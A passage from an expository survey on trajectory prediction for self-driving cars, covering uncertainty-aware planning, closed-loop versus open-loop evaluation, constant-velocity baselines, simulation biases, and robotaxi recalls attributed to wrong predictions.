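Shao and colleagues varied how much uncertainty the planner took into account while keeping the same basic network. They tested each version on the roughly 400 CommonRoad scenarios described earlier, which mix real and simulated traffic. The first version used one predicted path per neighbour. Others added a Gaussian spread, four modes, or an ensemble of five networks trained on different random samples of the data.

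| Uncertainty in the risk estimate | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| None | 20.6% |
| Spread | 15.4% |
| Spread and modes | 12.5% |
| Spread and ensemble | 10.7% |
| Spread, modes and ensemble | 7.8% |

The drop from 20.6% to 7.8% is about 50 fewer collisions, too many to be chance. The average speed also rose by about 5%, so the planner did not avoid collisions by driving more slowly. Differences between neighbouring rows are less certain. With five to ten networks, the collision rate ranged from 10.7% to 12.5% with no clear trend.

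The ensemble probably helps because one network can miss a manoeuvre that another predicts. If four of five networks give the oncoming car at the junction no chance of turning and the fifth gives it a probability of 0.25, a planner that uses one of the first four estimates plan A's risk as 0.0002, while the average over all five is 0.0202. The version with the lowest collision rate averages risk across the networks, but within each network it uses the mode with the highest risk. Taking the highest risk across the networks as well gave almost the same collision rate, 8.3%.

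An ensemble also improves the forecast. Its mean path had an average error of 0.67 metres, compared with 0.81 for a single network, so better accuracy may explain some of the drop in collisions.

The ensemble mattered most when Shao and colleagues hid some road users behind obstacles and added heavy noise to the measurements. The planner then collided in 22.7% of scenarios when it ignored uncertainty, 18.0% when it used spread and modes, and 12.8% when it used spread and the ensemble. Adding modes to spread and the ensemble did not lower the rate further.

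### Why accuracy on recordings predicts driving poorly

Most predictors are chosen by their displacement error on recorded traffic. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether this error predicts driving performance. They ran eight predictors in SUMMIT, a simulator of dense traffic that reacts to the ego vehicle, with 50 scenarios per predictor in each experiment. Of the two planners they used, RVO avoids a single predicted path per neighbour, while DESPOT samples many possible futures. The driving score combined safety, speed and comfort. Because DESPOT rarely caused collisions, they measured safety by how often the ego vehicle came within 1 metre of another road user.

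The predictors' average displacement error on fixed recordings did not correlate significantly with driving performance. DESPOT even tended to drive better with the predictors that had larger errors. When Tran and colleagues measured the error during the drives instead, it correlated strongly with performance. They attribute 77% of the mismatch with RVO, and 70% with DESPOT, to recorded traffic being unable to respond to the ego vehicle.

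At the junction, for example, a predictor that includes the turn makes the ego vehicle slow down, which makes the turn more likely. Each predictor therefore affects the traffic it has to forecast. Causation may also run partly the other way, because bad driving by the ego vehicle can cause sudden reactions that are hard to predict. Eight predictors is also a small sample for measuring a correlation.

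Computing time also affected driving scores. When the simulation ran in real time, constant velocity scored 0.753 and HiVT, a transformer that needed 24 ms per forecast, scored 0.616. When Tran and colleagues slowed the simulation by a factor of 30, constant velocity scored 0.761 and HiVT scored 0.753. Much of HiVT's disadvantage therefore came from its delay, but it still did not beat constant velocity in the slowed simulation.

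Bouzidi and colleagues studied the same question with newer predictors on the 50 interactive nuPlan scenes introduced earlier, in which neighbours replay their recorded motion. They compared a planner that used only the most likely mode with the corridor planner, which keeps a contingency plan for each group of modes. With 50 scenes, one collision changes a collision rate by 2 percentage points. Prediction error was measured during the drives, using the best of six predicted paths.

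| Predictor | Parameters | Error | Collisions, most likely mode | Collisions, contingency | Driving score, contingency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True future paths | None | 0 m | 12% | 2% | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 15.2 million | 0.87 m | 14% | 6% | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 3.9 million | 0.88 m | 10% | 4% | 0.836 |
| MTR | 65.2 million | 0.94 m | 12% | 8% | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 9.3 million | 0.98 m | 16% | 2% | 0.850 |
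| AutoBot | 1.5 million | 1.07 m | 14% | 8% | 0.790 |
| AutoBot-Mini | 0.74 million | 1.18 m | 14% | 4% | 0.805 |
| Simple motion rules | None | 1.52 to 2.93 m | 18% | 4% | 0.748 |

The choice of planner made more difference than the choice of predictor. Over all eight rows, the single-mode planner collided 55 times in 400 runs and the contingency planner 19 times. Part of this gain came from slower driving; with Wayformer, for example, the average speed fell from 9.4 to 8.2 m/s. The single-mode planner collided in six scenes even with the true future paths, so better prediction could not have prevented those collisions.

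Neither collision rate tracked prediction error among the learned predictors. MTR-Mini, which has 86% fewer parameters than MTR, had the best driving score of any learned predictor with the contingency planner. MTR-Mini collided once and MTR four times, which could be chance, but the result is evidence against using a much larger network to reduce the error by a few centimetres. Accuracy still mattered at the extremes, since the simple motion rules scored lowest with the contingency planner and the true paths scored highest.

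Tran and colleagues found only a weak correlation between driving performance and temporal consistency, which measures how little a forecast changes from one moment to the next. Bouzidi and colleagues, however, found that consistency mattered for the planner that used one mode. That planner scored 0.585 with AutoBot, whose forecasts changed most, and 0.697 with MTR. This is probably because a planner that follows only the top mode changes course whenever a different mode becomes the top one, while a planner that accounts for several modes is barely affected.

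Da and colleagues found that more accurate forecasts were associated with slightly worse driving across 9,059 nuScenes scenarios. They propose a different score, which uses a small network to estimate the probability P that a scene is critical. The score is P times the spread of the predicted paths, plus (1 − P) times the negative displacement error. It correlated positively with driving performance for all three predictors, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.27. That is better than displacement error, but the score explains at most about 7% of the variation in driving performance between scenes.

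Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, tested end-to-end driving models in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from 3D reconstructions of real drives. For one model, plans from runs that ended in a collision were closer to the human path (a median of 1.2 metres) than plans from completed runs (2.0 metres). Smoothing the middle of each plan changed its average distance from the human path by only 3 centimetres, but raised the driving score from 23.1 to 39.6 out of 100. These results concern the ego vehicle's own plans, not forecasts of its neighbours, but they show that a distance averaged over a path can miss the part that causes a crash.

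### How far a constant-velocity forecast goes

On nuPlan, a planner can score highly with a simple forecast. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) introduced PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that assumes every neighbour keeps its present velocity. It combines five target speeds with three lateral positions into 15 candidate plans and simulates each for 4 seconds. It then scores the plans for collisions, progress and comfort, and brakes hard if the best one would hit something within 2 seconds.

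Over 1,118 scenarios, PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 with reactive traffic and 93 with replayed traffic. The best learned planner in the comparison scored 72 and 73. Without its constant-velocity forecast of its neighbours' motion, PDM-Closed scored 86 with reactive traffic, so the forecast added 6 points. A perfect predictor could have added at most 8 more.

This result reflects nuPlan more than prediction in general. Bouzidi and colleagues note that most nuPlan scenarios involve steady driving or standing still, so they selected 50 interactive ones. PDM-Closed also chooses plans with a scoring function that closely resembles the benchmark's own, and it does not change lanes. A constant-velocity forecast never includes the turn at the junction, but that omission has little effect on the score when most scenes are easy.

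Newer results on a harder set of nuPlan scenarios show smaller gaps between the methods. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* reports 79.3 for its best textbook planner with constant-velocity forecasts and reactive traffic, and 75.2 for PDM-Closed. A learned diffusion planner had the highest score, 82.0, when its output went through rule-based refinement, and scored 69.2 without it. The scenarios were chosen because they are hard for PDM-Closed, so its score is probably lower than it would be on a neutral selection.

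*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* also separated planner errors from forecast errors in HUGSIM. It took UniAD, an end-to-end model that detects road users and forecasts their motion internally, and replaced only the final planner with each of 16 textbook planners. The best one raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8. UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 of the 436 runs. In 31 of those runs, the best textbook planner completed the route using the same detection and forecasting network, so the paper attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner.

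The improvement was largest with standing and oncoming cars, whose forecast positions the textbook planner checks at every time step. When a simulated car deliberately steered at the ego vehicle, the textbook planner did no better than UniAD's. The other 151 crashes could have come from detection, forecasting, the textbook planner's own limits or situations no planner could escape.

### What replayed and simulated traffic distort

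According to Dauner and colleagues, replayed neighbours are unrealistically aggressive because they may drive into an ego vehicle that has slowed down. Objects can also suddenly appear in front of an ego vehicle that gets ahead of the recorded drive. nuPlan's reactive traffic is instead unrealistically passive, because it follows the lane centre and brakes for the car in front.

Replay can make merging look too easy as well. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, note that a recorded gap is guaranteed to open, so a network trained on replay can learn to wait for it instead of negotiating. They train a network to predict the ego vehicle's own path. During training, it follows its predictions for 2 seconds at a time and learns to recover from its mistakes, while some simulated neighbours react. In tests with replayed traffic, it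 had up to 27.0% fewer collisions on nuScenes and up to 79.5% fewer at DeepScenario's dense junctions than the same network trained only on recordings.

*Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) also found that the benefit of closed-loop training depends on how often the car replans. When the car followed one 6-second prediction to the end, training in closed loop made little difference compared with training on recordings. At the highest replanning rate, closed-loop training cut collisions by 22% on nuScenes, 35% on DeepScenario and 17% on Argoverse 2. A test that scores one forecast per scene would therefore not show this difference, although a car on the road replans continuously. Both studies concern the ego vehicle's path, so they support closed-loop testing but do not measure the effect of better forecasts for neighbours.

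### Recalls that name a wrong prediction

Real crashes have also been traced to prediction errors. In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi rear-ended an articulated bus in San Francisco. In its recall report to NHTSA, which covered 300 vehicles, Cruise attributed the crash to software that could inaccurately predict the movement of articulated vehicles. The rear section of the bus had blocked the car's view of the front section, and the car responded to the predicted movement of the front section instead of to the rear section braking ahead of it.

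In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stretched across two lanes. Waymo's February 2024 recall report, which covered 444 vehicles, attributed the crashes to an incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion, caused by the persistent mismatch between its orientation and the tow truck's. The second crash is an example of the correlated misses that Luo and colleagues warned about.

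The bus and the pickup each moved in a way that did not fit the software's description of it, so neither crash resembles the rare turn at the junction. Adjusting the mode probabilities would not have corrected those descriptions. A method that detects unfamiliar scenes might have helped, if it had made the car slow down. The 2025 Zoox recall, which involved an "inaccurately confident prediction", is closer to a calibration problem.

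These reports show that wrong predictions cause crashes, but not how often. A company files a recall after it identifies a defect, and it writes the explanation itself. The reports leave out wrong predictions that led only to hard braking, or to nothing because the other driver gave way.

### Why fleet statistics cannot isolate the predictor

A fleet's crash rate depends on detection, prediction, planning, the choice of roads and weather, and the behaviour of other drivers, who cause many of the crashes. Most public crash reports describe how the vehicles moved and what they hit, but not the probabilities the software had assigned beforehand. A car that stops for a turning vehicle may have predicted the turn correctly or only kept a large margin. Neither case results in a crash, so the crash rate does not distinguish them.

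Driving tests also produce too few collisions to detect a better predictor. Suppose a fleet has one injury crash per million miles, wrong predictions cause a tenth of these crashes, and a new predictor prevents half of that tenth. The rate falls from 1.00 to 0.95 per million miles. Each software version would need to drive about 3.1 billion miles before the expected difference reached two standard errors. The company would change many other parts of the software over that distance.

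A company can compare predictors more quickly by running two of them on the same recorded drives and finding the moments when they would lead to different plans. This removes differences in roads, weather and traffic. But the recording shows only how other drivers responded to the plan the car followed, so estimating whether the other plan would have led to a crash requires simulating their reactions to it.
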